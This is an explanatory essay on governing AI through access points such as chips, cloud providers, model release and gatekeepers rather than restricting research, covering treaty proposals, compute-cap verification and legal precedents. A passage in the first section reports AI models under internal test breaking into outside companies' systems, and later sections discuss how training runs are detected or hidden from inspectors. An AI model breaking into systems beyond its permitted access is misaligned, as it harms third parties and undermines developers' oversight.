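# Governing access to AI instead of AI research: chips, laboratories, distribution and harmful uses as points of control

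## What it means to govern access to AI instead of AI research

Governing access to artificial intelligence (AI) means putting legal controls on the stages an AI system passes through before it can do harm, such as a chip sale, a cloud account, the release of a finished system or a payment, while leaving research alone. The idea is a few years old. When the European Parliament was still debating the EU's AI Act, most governments wanted to regulate AI either where companies create it or where people use it. An article from the United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, suggested another option, in which companies that rent out computing power could check who their customers are and what they are running. The article took this idea from Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation.

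Lawmaking has increased since then. US state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for policymakers (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). The bills cover subjects from deepfakes to rogue AI systems, and they apply to different kinds of companies. Following one AI system from the chips to its final use helps show which companies control what.

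### From an idea to a harm

Suppose a fraudster empties people's bank accounts using a service built on a language model, a program that produces text. The first stage leading to that service is research, in which somebody works out a better way to build or train such a model and often publishes it. Nobody has strong control over this stage, because universities, companies and hobbyists in many countries read the same papers.

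To turn the idea into a working system, a company needs chips, specifically graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar processors, which do huge numbers of calculations at once. The processing power they provide is called compute. A few firms, chiefly Nvidia, design these chips, and even fewer manufacture them. The chips sit in data centres, and a developer either owns a data centre or rents time in someone else's, an arrangement known as "the cloud". Amazon, Microsoft and Google run most of the cloud that AI developers use.

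The developer then trains the model by feeding it an enormous quantity of data and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until the output improves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are called frontier developers. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while running the finished model takes only a few. Outsiders are therefore much more likely to notice someone training a frontier model than someone using one.

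The developer then decides whether and how to release the model. It can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, which lets it cut off a customer. It can publish the weights, making it an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and alter. Or it can use the model only inside the company, which is called internal deployment. In this example, a small firm buys access and builds an application on top of the model. The fraudster opens an account with that firm, an email provider delivers the messages, and the harm happens when a victim's bank transfers the money.

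Almost every company in this story controlled an access point, a stage at which someone can grant or refuse access. An access point is also a chokepoint if few actors control it and it is hard to bypass. The factory that makes the best chips is a chokepoint, but the email account is only an access point because the fraudster can open another one elsewhere.

Real supply chains are more complicated than this. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to trace the links between about 9,700 organisations, and describes the result as a network. A supplier is "upstream" of its customer, who is "downstream", but one firm is often both, and data from users flows back upstream to improve the models. For example, a rule for cloud providers applies to Google, which also trains models and sells applications.

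### A map of seven stages

For this reason Curl and Rozenshtein sort the field by the role an organisation plays, whatever else it does. Their map has seven stages.

| Stage | Example of a control | A weakness of acting there |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chip designers and manufacturers | Limits on chip exports | Stops good and bad uses alike |
| 2. Cloud compute providers | Identity checks on customers | Developers can move to providers abroad |
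| 3. Data suppliers | Consent before collecting biometric data | Suppliers can work from other countries |
| 4. Model developers | Safety tests before release | "Safe enough" is hard to define, and developers can tune models to the test |
| 5. Application deployers | Duty to report malfunctions | Some products fall between agencies |
| 6. Enabling platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks | Checks on buyers of sensitive goods | Billions of transactions, many false alarms |
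| 7. End users | Ordinary criminal and liability law | Acts after the harm, and culprits are hard to find |

Research has no stage of its own here. It appears only as one of the things that model developers do.

The order of the stages matters because, as Curl and Rozenshtein argue, controls further upstream are blunter. The same chip can serve a medical laboratory or a weapons programme, so an export limit holds back both. A marketplace operator can see each order and refuse one while allowing the next. Blunt controls do little damage when a harm is the same in every setting, as in their example of child sexual abuse material, but they do a lot when the harm depends on context, as with a fake video that might be a lie or satire. More precise controls require somebody to watch individual uses, and the firms downstream may lack the staff or the motive to do it.

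### The object of a rule and its point of enforcement

A law against selling alcohol to children aims to stop children drinking, but the police enforce it against shops and bars. The object of a rule is the conduct or outcome that lawmakers want to prevent, and the point of enforcement is the actor or stage at which officials apply it. Bars, like banks that check their customers for money laundering, are gatekeepers, third parties who can prevent someone else's wrongdoing by withholding a service. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes proposals to make cloud companies gatekeepers for AI by requiring them to keep records on their customers, verify what they report and cut off those who break the rules.

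Controlling access can be a way to restrict AI development in general. A general development restriction limits the making of more capable AI, whatever people will use it for. Governments could enforce such a restriction on researchers, but the best-known designs mostly enforce it by controlling access. In the plan that Barnett analyses, states forbid training above a compute threshold, an amount of computation at which a legal duty begins. They also move large clusters of chips into monitored data centres and track the production of new chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) likewise builds its "pause button" out of controls on chip fabrication, hardware distribution and user access. Officials could use the same chip licence to restrict AI development in general, by refusing it to everybody, or to keep chips from a few military buyers.

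In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) similarly complains that people who say "regulate AI" conflate the use of AI within a country with the development of more capable AI worldwide. They then assume that regulating the second is as feasible as regulating the first. The distinction is right, but it doesn't settle where rules would be enforced, and both kinds of regulation would be enforced at many of the same points. Barnett writes that slowing or steering AI development takes largely the same infrastructure as halting it. He considers this an advantage because it keeps a later halt possible. Someone who supports a chip registry but wants research to stay free should be less comfortable with this overlap, because the registry could later help halt that research.

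The view examined here is therefore narrower than "act at access points". It holds that governance should target particular harms and be enforced at points between research and those harms, so research is neither the target nor a point of enforcement.

### Four premises

Written out as an argument, the view rests on four premises:

1. Research is knowledge, which is hard to observe and cheap to copy.
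2. Serious harm must pass through a few controllable points.
3. Control at those points costs less in lost benefits than restricting research.
4. Little serious harm arises before those points.

The first and third are reasons not to govern research. The second is the claim that governing access can work, and the fourth is the claim that it is enough.

Koonin accepts much of this argument but denies the second premise. He notes that the main methods behind language models are in the open literature, and that restraint would mean forgoing better diagnostics and faster drug development. But he thinks AI has no physical chokepoints like those that make nuclear inspection possible, because chips are on sale, copying a weight file takes seconds, and a training run on rented machines looks from outside like weather forecasting. Curl and Rozenshtein think chips are a chokepoint, because few firms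 make them and chip time taken by one user is unavailable to anyone else. The disagreement is partly about scale. Koonin's example is a model with 70 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), which is modest by 2026 standards. A training run on 100,000 GPUs would be much harder to disguise as weather forecasting.

The first premise, that research is hard to observe and easy to copy, is also only partly right. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models and found that, among the smaller ones, some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others to reach the same performance. Much of the know-how behind this gap stays inside companies. It is hard to observe, but it is plainly not easy to copy, or the gap would close.

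A deeper problem is that the second and third premises are in tension. Control is firmest at the chip stage, where few firms operate, but it is also least precise there and sacrifices the most benefits. Refusing access further downstream sacrifices fewer benefits but is easier to get around. Whether a stage in between is hard enough to evade and preserves enough of the benefits depends on the harm, as four cases show.

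### Four test cases

**A method that cuts training compute tenfold.** Suppose a law covers training runs above 10²⁶ calculations, and a researcher publishes a method that gives the same result with a tenth of the work. A model that used to need 2 × 10²⁶ calculations now needs 2 × 10²⁵, so the law no longer covers it, though nobody has broken a rule. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a tenfold saving takes between seven months and a little over two years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured efficiency gains (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of compute) to a single design change, from older networks called LSTMs to the Transformer that underlies today's language models. It also finds that the gains shrink at small scale, so a method that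 saves tenfold in a giant run may save less for someone with few chips.

Chip controls would still constrain the leading companies. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to the amount of compute, so a leading company would probably use any efficiency gain to build a bigger model. The controls would work less well on followers, because the compute that major developers needed to reach one fixed, modest test score fell 50-fold in about two years. A dangerous level of capability stays dangerous after the frontier has moved on, and more people can reach it every year. Barnett concludes that restraining AI progress for more than a few months would probably require some limits on research. That seems correct for a halt, but someone who only wants to prevent fraud or poisonings can still use controls at the later stages. For that purpose, Barnett's paper weakens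 the case for only one point of control.

The fourth premise is weakest when a model is used only inside the company that made it. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models under internal test, including a research prototype it never meant to release, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models got into real outside systems during routine pre-release tests. One of those models was also for internal research. None of these cases involved a customer or a release. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, regards the pattern as temporary, because for now only AI developers have models above a certain threshold of danger, so the visible accidents happen there. He may well be right about the cause of the pattern, but the break-ins still happened before most access controls begin.

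Developers increasingly use their strongest models to automate AI research, with little outside oversight (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*). *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) traces this gap in the law to product regulation, which assumes that risk comes from outside use and that duties start when a product enters the market. One US federal bill examined in the paper forbids non-compliant deployment but defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so the ban doesn't cover a model used only inside it. A defender of access control can reply that the company is also an access point, since it decides which networks and tools a model can reach. That reply works, but the model is doing research, often with no clear moment when experiment becomes operation, so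 a rule about what it may access is to some extent a rule about how the laboratory does its research.

In an open-weight release, the last firm control over the model is the developer's decision whether to publish the weights. The weights of the top open models come to about one terabyte, by Barnett's figures, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. After publication no one can recall them, and control is left to platforms, payment firms and the law on users. The first premise applies to weights as much as to ideas, because both are easy to copy once they are public. Before publication, weights differ from ideas because they sit on a few servers and took a great deal of money to make, so someone can refuse to release them.

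Keeping open-weight models off the internet can also do harm. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face defended itself with an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. A rule keeping such models off the internet would have removed that defence. The third premise compares access control with restricting research, but for open weights the difference between them is smaller than it appears, because outside researchers and defenders are among those who would lose access.

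The case for governing access is strongest when harm comes through an app built on someone else's model, as in the fraud example. The developer can close the app maker's account, the app maker can close the fraudster's, and the bank can hold the transfer, all without researchers changing anything. The difficulty is deciding which of them must act. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that the firms deploying a model are often smaller and less skilled than its developer, yet they adapt it to the setting where harm occurs. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of a user who relies on false medical information from an AI system. The developer could have trained more caution into the model, the deployer could have added a warning, the platform could have labelled the content, and the user could have checked it. The usual legal answer is to put the duty on whoever can prevent the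 harm most cheaply, but Curl and Rozenshtein concede that reasonable people will disagree about who that is.

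## Restricting AI research and development in general

A government can slow AI development, regardless of what people use AI for, in three ways. It can cap the number of calculations used to train any one model. It can ban certain research by forbidding people to run particular experiments or to publish or teach the results. Or it can declare a moratorium on all work towards more capable systems, including bigger training runs, better methods and usually better chips.

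People often call compute caps, research bans and moratoriums a "pause", but they restrict researchers in different ways. A cap alone still lets researchers publish a method that needs a tenth of the compute, which would weaken the cap. A research ban addresses this by making the discovery itself illegal, and a moratorium needs both the cap and the ban.

### A draft treaty that bans research

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft of a moratorium, modelled partly on the treaties against nuclear and chemical weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has the most developed research clauses of any such draft, and comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. It is meant to stop anyone from building AI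 that is much smarter than humans at every cognitive task until researchers know how to do so safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

The proposed cap would forbid new training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, slightly less than many leading models of 2025 needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had already passed the cap by mid-2025, but could not train them much further.

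Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they give three reasons for doing it anyway. First, they estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, so a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations when the treaty starts would take fewer than 10²² a little over four years later, few enough that nobody would have to report it. Second, progress also comes in jumps, which give less warning. Third, some approach other than today's neural networks might need far less compute from the start. If research continued, governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible. This is their best argument, because limiting the freedom of a few thousand specialists would protect the privacy of everyone who owns a computer.

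Article VIII of the draft restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train
- ways of spreading training across many sites, or of otherwise evading the cap
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Countries that join may not fund, host, teach, publish or otherwise support prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, stays legal as long as it doesn't advance general capabilities.

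A new international agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would decide which research to restrict. Its research division would sort restricted work into "controlled" research, which could continue under monitoring, and "prohibited" research. The agency would answer to an Executive Council that at first has two members, the United States and China, each with a veto, so a computer scientist in Brazil would work under a list controlled by two foreign governments. In urgent cases the agency's head could change the restrictions immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

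Verification, under Article IX, relies mostly on watching people. Each country sets up an agency that stays in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punishes violations and takes reports of accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, follow where they work, and place auditors inside organisations that used to do AI research. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But they also estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI, and concede that a few of them might escape notice while working on an alternative approach with ordinary computers. That is a serious gap, since alternative approaches are one of their reasons for restricting research.

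The inspection clause is also weak, because inspectors can demand entry to a suspected site within 24 hours only if every member of the Executive Council agrees. The United States and China could each block inspections on their own soil, so each would have to rely on its own intelligence services to watch the other.

### The difficulty of defining forbidden research

The draft restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Officials would have to judge how much a piece of mathematics contributes to developing something that nobody has built.

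The exemption for specific applications doesn't make this much easier. Google researchers introduced the Transformer in a 2017 paper on machine translation, which is a specific application, so an official applying the treaty's test that year would probably have allowed it. The test can also restrict too much, because safety researchers who work out why a model makes mistakes have often also found out how to train a better one. The clause on chips covers energy savings because a data centre that uses less electricity is easier to hide.

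The draft deals with this by letting officials revise the definitions to keep up with the field, but that makes it harder for researchers to know in advance what is legal. US nuclear law has had a similar problem since 1946. Under the "born secret" doctrine, information about making nuclear weapons is classified from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on the doctrine. Nuclear censors at least knew what to look for, such as the critical mass of plutonium or the layout of a bomb, whereas an improved training method looks the same whether it is used in a translation app or a dangerous model.

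### A pause without a research ban

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* avoids the problem of defining AI research by not restricting it. Its "pause button" would stop training runs above a threshold, which might start at 10²⁵ calculations. Chips would have built-in limits on how much they can compute, or would need a licence to keep working, and a registry would record who owns them. Governments would also set production quotas for chips, as the US Drug Enforcement Administration does each year for controlled substances.

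Under the pause button proposal, research would continue, so the compute threshold would have to keep falling as methods improve. An expert panel would run broad capability tests, measure how little compute is now needed to reach a given score, and lower the limit to match. MIRI's treaty would instead try to stop the methods from improving.

Keeping up with them is difficult for two reasons. First, much of the equipment isn't ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews several treaty proposals, including this one, and finds that they all depend on tools that aren't yet reliable enough, such as meters built into chips. Second, a lower threshold can be reached with fewer chips, and small data centres are easier to hide than large ones. Koonin's first objection to restricting AI development at all is also that inspectors might not be able to find them.

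### Koonin's first constraint: verification

Koonin argues that the difficulty of verification, national self-interest and the benefits of AI all stand in the way of restraining AI development worldwide. With nuclear weapons, inspectors can visit enrichment plants, count fissile material and detect tests from far away. He writes that an AI programme has no "unique observable footprint", so a training run on rented computers could look like weather forecasting.

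That is wrong about machines that an inspector or a cloud company can reach. When many chips train a model together, they alternate about once a second between calculation, which draws a lot of power, and communication, which draws less. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used synthetic data to simulate a power meter at the edge of a data centre. They found that it would detect at least 96% of training runs when the operator wasn't hiding them, though other machinery with a regular cycle could cause false alarms. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power draw of a single real chip and could tell training from both ordinary use of a model and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy. In Koonin's example the cluster is rented, so the cloud company can see even more. *Governing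 Through the Cloud* (2024) cites software that identified AI workloads with 95% accuracy from technical data of this kind.

Controls on chips depend on knowing where the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre must be for outsiders to miss it. A site with 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which satellites can usually spot. The cooling units for 1,000 H100s look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. In the one satellite study the paper relies on, software found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size.

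Those figures assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, though the upper end would be difficult. Even their power use might not reveal them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers. Sales records set a rough limit on how many chips anyone could hide. About 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips can be traced to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for.

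What a hidden site could do depends on the cap. The table assumes that the chips run at 40% of their rated speed.

| Cap on a training run | Proposed by | Time for 1,000 hidden H100s to reach it | Time for 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ calculations | MIRI draft | About a month | About 3 days |
| 10²⁵ | Pause button | About 10 months | About a month |
| 10²⁷ | Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare | About 80 years | About 8 years |

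Koonin's argument becomes stronger as the cap gets stricter. A treaty that allowed everything up to 10²⁷ calculations could probably be verified today, because a cheat would need a site too large to hide. MIRI's cap could not be verified by satellite, since a training run at a site that looks like a supermarket could exceed it within weeks. Koonin's example of a 70-billion-parameter model falls between these two cases. Meta trained a model of that size, Llama 3, on about 15 trillion tokens (word fragments), which takes roughly 6 × 10²⁴ calculations, or six months on 1,000 H100s.

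Verification at small sites would have to depend on whistleblowers and records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that whistleblower programmes and records of who has handled each chip could work even if a cheater split the training across small clusters. Koonin doesn't discuss either method. Both are less certain than a satellite image, but nuclear inspectors also rely on informants and records, and Koonin counts nuclear inspection as a partial success.

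### Koonin's second constraint: national self-interest

Koonin's second argument is that countries sign agreements and then break them once they see what they must give up. He cites the Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris climate agreements, whose results fell far short of their promises. He expects compliance with an AI treaty to be worse, because a country that holds back gives up military power as well as money. He thinks the treaty would mostly restrain open societies, which he sees as the wrong side to restrain, because they would comply publicly while closed societies complied only when it suited them.

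Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and they agree that neither government is worried enough to sign a treaty. But they argue that a government would want the treaty out of self-interest if it believed superintelligence would probably kill everyone, because winning the race to build it would then be no advantage.

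So the disagreement depends on what governments believe about the danger. Koonin's argument is a good objection to a halt by one country and to a treaty negotiated now, but it would be much weaker after a disaster that frightened both the American and Chinese governments. Even without such a disaster, a government can want to restrict chip sales to a rival for ordinary competitive reasons.

His own recommendations have the same problem. He favours narrow agreements on a few terrible uses, such as designing biological weapons, because he thinks such agreements are easier to verify. But if inspectors can't find a large training run, they are very unlikely to find someone using a finished model on a handful of chips to get answers about pathogens. His most convincing example is the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which works because companies check a physical product at the point of sale.

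### Koonin's third constraint: the benefits of AI

The third argument concerns domestic politics. Koonin argues that many people would lose something if AI stopped improving, including oncologists, farmers, software developers and teachers, whereas few lose anything when their country doesn't build nuclear weapons. He thinks no government could resist pressure from all of these groups for long. Public opposition to AI doesn't change his mind, because he sees it as mostly about how people use AI in hiring, policing and the media, and hardly about whether to develop it.

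MIRI's draft partly addresses this. It allows existing models to stay in use, and the international agency can exempt medical technology or self-driving cars even from the cap. A hospital would keep its diagnostic tools and might get better ones. But exemptions work only for tools that do one thing. Koonin's list also includes software development and mathematical research, where the useful tool is often a general-purpose model. An exemption that allowed better models for programmers would also allow better models for everyone else.

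The loss of AI's benefits seems the hardest of the three constraints for a long halt because it only gets worse with time, whereas inspectors may get better at finding chips and governments may change their minds about the danger. If a halt works, nothing terrible happens, so every year voters can see more clearly what they are missing, while the danger becomes harder to picture. Scher and colleagues point to tens of thousands of people who signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence. But signing a statement takes little effort and is weak evidence of what people would put up with for decades.

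### The case that stopping is easier than regulating

Some supporters of a halt make the opposite argument about feasibility. They say that rival powers would find it harder to regulate how people use AI than to stop developing it.

If the United States and China agreed to allow AI for some purposes and forbid it for others, they would have to decide which computations are acceptable and update those decisions as the technology changes. They would also need tests for whether a model is safe, but no existing set of tests can establish that, and each side could train its models to pass. A user can also break a forbidden task into steps that each look harmless. The two countries could dispute any of these judgments. Under a complete stop, they would only have to check whether anyone is making or running AI chips.

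Restrictions also differ in how much warning a violation gives. If both countries have full data centres running under agreed rules, either can leave the agreement and start a forbidden project the same day. The other might have months to respond, or only days if the project just modifies an existing model. If the countries have dismantled the factories and the data centres, a violator has to rebuild them first, which would take years.

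This argument is largely right about enforcement. A rule with no exceptions is easier to police than one with hundreds, and chip production depends on a few companies. But most of the difficulty is in whether any government would agree to a stop, which is deliberately left out of the argument. A country's reasons for cheating on a treaty would mostly be the same as its reasons for refusing to sign. A complete stop would also give up much more than MIRI's draft would. Scher and colleagues considered shutting down chip production and destroying existing chips, and decided that the extra warning time didn't clearly justify these measures.

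The comparison also depends on the harm a rule is meant to prevent. People who fear superintelligence think a single violation anywhere could be fatal, so to them a rule that is sometimes evaded is nearly useless. If the concern is fraud, a rule that stops most of it is a success, and dismantling the chip industry would be absurd. The argument that stopping is easier therefore applies to a particular kind of catastrophe and gives no reason to prefer a halt for the other harms that AI laws address.

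### Earlier attempts to restrict knowledge

Governments and scientists have tried to restrict research before. Scher and colleagues cite American controls on cryptography, the science of secret codes, as a precedent for their research clauses, but the way those controls ended is less encouraging for their proposal.

From the 1950s the United States treated encryption as a weapon, so exporting it without a licence was a crime. In 1976 two academics, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published a method that let strangers communicate secretly without first sharing a key. After that the government no longer had the knowledge to itself, but it could still restrict products, so American companies sold deliberately weakened software abroad. By the 1990s online shopping needed strong encryption everywhere. Activists printed algorithms in books and on T-shirts, and the programmer Phil Zimmermann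 put a free encryption program on the internet.

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a paper on an encryption method together with its source code. The State Department told him he would have to register as an arms dealer and get a licence. He sued, and in May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him by two to one. Judge Fletcher wrote that the rules violated the First Amendment because they amounted to a licensing scheme for publication that gave officials "boundless discretion" over scientific expression.

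*Bernstein* left open whether governments can license the publication of code, though people often cite it as settling that they can't. In September 1999 the same court voted to rehear the case before a larger panel, and Chief Judge Hug's order (1999) in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice* withdrew the earlier opinion. Before the larger panel could rule, the government relaxed its export rules. In January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed companies to export any encryption product to private users in all destinations. The accompanying announcement, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000), also exempted foreign employees in the United States from needing an export licence to work on encryption. A few months later, another appeals court held in *Junger v.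 Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but it didn't decide how far the protection goes.

Commerce did at least as much as the courts to end the controls. Still, the reasoning in *Bernstein* would matter to anyone trying to carry out MIRI's draft in the United States. If officials can move the boundary of a ban on publishing or teaching certain methods overnight, they have the sort of discretion Judge Fletcher objected to. The government would answer that the danger is far greater than with encryption, and no court has ruled on whether that would justify such a ban.

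Biologists have had more success with narrower aims. In July 1974 a group of American scientists asked colleagues worldwide to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The following February, at a conference in Asilomar, California, researchers replaced the pause with rules that matched safety precautions to the risk of each experiment. A few experiments stayed off limits, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs. No inspectors enforced the pause, and Soviet scientists carried on, some of them in a secret weapons programme. Those who took part kept to it for several reasons that don't apply to AI. The scientists could say exactly which experiments they meant, few laboratories could do them, no industry yet depended on the results, and the pause lasted only seven months.

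In the third case, the US government restricted research through funding. In October 2014 it stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread. It ended the pause in December 2017, once it had a procedure for reviewing such proposals. The government didn't have to censor papers or search laboratories, because the researchers depended on federal grants that it could withhold. In the terms used for AI, the grant was an access point, but withholding it couldn't stop a laboratory with private or foreign money.

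That limit would matter far more for AI, because the leading developers are private companies. A freeze on government grants would stop some university work but barely affect the companies training the largest models. For those companies, the nearest equivalent to a grant is a supply of chips, which may explain why even people who want to restrict research build so much of their plans around hardware.

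### Research exemptions in current AI law

Lawmakers have so far mostly left research alone. The EU's AI Act has two exemptions for it. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) is broader and excludes any research, testing or development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, except testing in real-world conditions. A European laboratory may therefore build a system that reads employees' emotions at work, even though Article 5 forbids selling or using one for most purposes.

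The EU AI Act comes closest to regulating development in Article 52, which requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ training calculations. The pause button's suggested limit is the same, but under the Act a company that passes it may continue training, subject to further safety duties.

China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering such a service. A Chinese company can therefore run a powerful model for its own engineers without these rules applying. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a company that puts an AI system into service for its own use loses the exemption in Article 2(8), even if it never sells the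 system.

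## When control of one point in a supply chain works

A law that doesn't restrict AI research has to prevent harm after the research is done, usually by making some company refuse to supply a product or service. Lawyers and economists worked out when such refusals succeed long before anyone applied the idea to AI, mostly by studying corporate fraud, accidents and trade sanctions. The lawyers asked whether a company will refuse the right customers, and the economists asked what those customers do once they are refused.

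### Kraakman's conditions for a gatekeeper

In 1986 the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman set out four conditions for punishing gatekeepers who let wrongdoing through. He was thinking of lawyers and accountants whose clients commit fraud. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes the conditions and applies them to the internet. They are easiest to see with a pharmacist who must check prescriptions before selling opioid painkillers:

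1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoer deters it. The threat of prison doesn't deter many people who are addicted.
2. The third party has too little reason of its own to prevent the misconduct. A pharmacist earns money on every sale.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else they could shop. Every pharmacy asks for a prescription, so trying the next one doesn't help.
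4. Legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost. Checking a prescription takes a few minutes.

Reliability is usually the hardest of these to achieve. A buyer whom every pharmacy refuses can still find a street dealer.

Kraakman also considered the harm to innocent people, which can be large even when a check is accurate. Suppose a seller receives 100,000 orders, 100 of them from criminals. Its check catches 80% of the criminals and wrongly refuses 2% of everyone else. The seller stops 80 criminals and turns away 1,998 honest customers, about 25 for each criminal stopped. That may be justified for explosives but not for concert tickets.

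How much a gatekeeper must know depends on its role. In Kraakman's terms, a bouncer turns away people who fail a simple test, a chaperone watches over a client through a long relationship, and a whistleblower reports suspicions to the authorities. A pharmacist is mostly a bouncer. A website that had to chaperone its users would need to judge whether each message was true, which Zittrain considers "no easy task". Companies in a supply chain often know too little to be chaperones. Cen and colleagues cite earlier work on an "accountability horizon", beyond which a firm knows little about anyone except its own contract partners.

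A badly designed duty can make companies look for misuse even less, because any rule that punishes them for what they know gives them a reason not to find out. In 1991 the online service CompuServe won a defamation case because a court believed it couldn't screen what its users uploaded. In 1995 another court treated its competitor Prodigy as a publisher, with heavier liability, because Prodigy did screen messages. An online service could therefore lower its legal risk by ignoring what its users wrote. Congress overrode the Prodigy decision the following year.

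Gatekeepers also tend to depend on the clients they are supposed to police. An investment bank that turns down a suspicious client loses the fee. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, examines a proposed remedy, borrowed from money-laundering law, that gives gatekeepers immunity for reporting their suspicions to a regulator. If the immunity is broad, a bank that has filed its report has little reason to keep checking. If it is narrow, reporting adds expense and may even increase the bank's liability by showing that it knew of warning signs. Tuch still supports the proposal, but he thinks gatekeeper liability in general is very hard to justify, because its supporters must show that adding it deters wrongdoing at lower cost than punishing the wrongdoers alone.

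### When several companies could have prevented the harm

Lawyers call the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply the least-cost avoider. American courts usually credit the idea to the judge and scholar Guido Calabresi. Placing liability on that party avoids wasted effort, just as only one of two barges about to collide needs to change course.

Making the least-cost avoider liable works badly when neither party knows which of them that is. Suppose either of two firms could prevent a loss of 100, one by spending 60 and the other by spending 70. After an accident, a court will make the firm with the lower cost of prevention pay for the loss. Beforehand, each firm knows only its own cost and thinks there is an even chance that the other's is lower, so it expects to pay 50 if the accident happens. Neither firm will spend 60 or 70 to avoid an expected payment of 50, so a loss of 100 occurs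 that one of them could have prevented for 60.

Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, describe a "tragedy of common safety", in which each party may leave precautions to the other because it pays for its own while both benefit. They find that fines for careless conduct work better than liability for accidents, because a party that owes a fine whether or not an accident happens can't save money by relying on the other to be careful. Their result assumes an ideal regulator, though, and they acknowledge that real regulators may be influenced by the companies they regulate.

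Sometimes no single company could have prevented the harm, so naming one least-cost avoider would not help. In a fraudulent share sale, for example, the lawyers may have read only the contracts and the accountants only the books, while the fraud is visible only to someone who has read both. Tuch's *Multiple Gatekeepers* argues that earlier theory overlooked such cases by assuming that each gatekeeper could stop a fraud alone, and it suggests rules that compel gatekeepers to cooperate.

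### Substitution

A gatekeeper that refuses every wrongdoer still fails if the wrongdoers can manage without its product. The easier the product is to replace, the less they lose when they are refused.

Take a workshop that makes bicycles and loses half its supply of wheels. Nothing can replace a wheel, so it makes half as many bicycles. Now take a producer whose output depends on a controlled input X and on everything else it uses, Z, according to the formula

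output = X^0.3 × Z^0.7

If X halves and Z stays the same, output falls by only 19%, because 0.5^0.3 is about 0.81. The producer can restore output by using about 35% more of the other inputs, since 1.35^0.7 × 0.81 is roughly 1.

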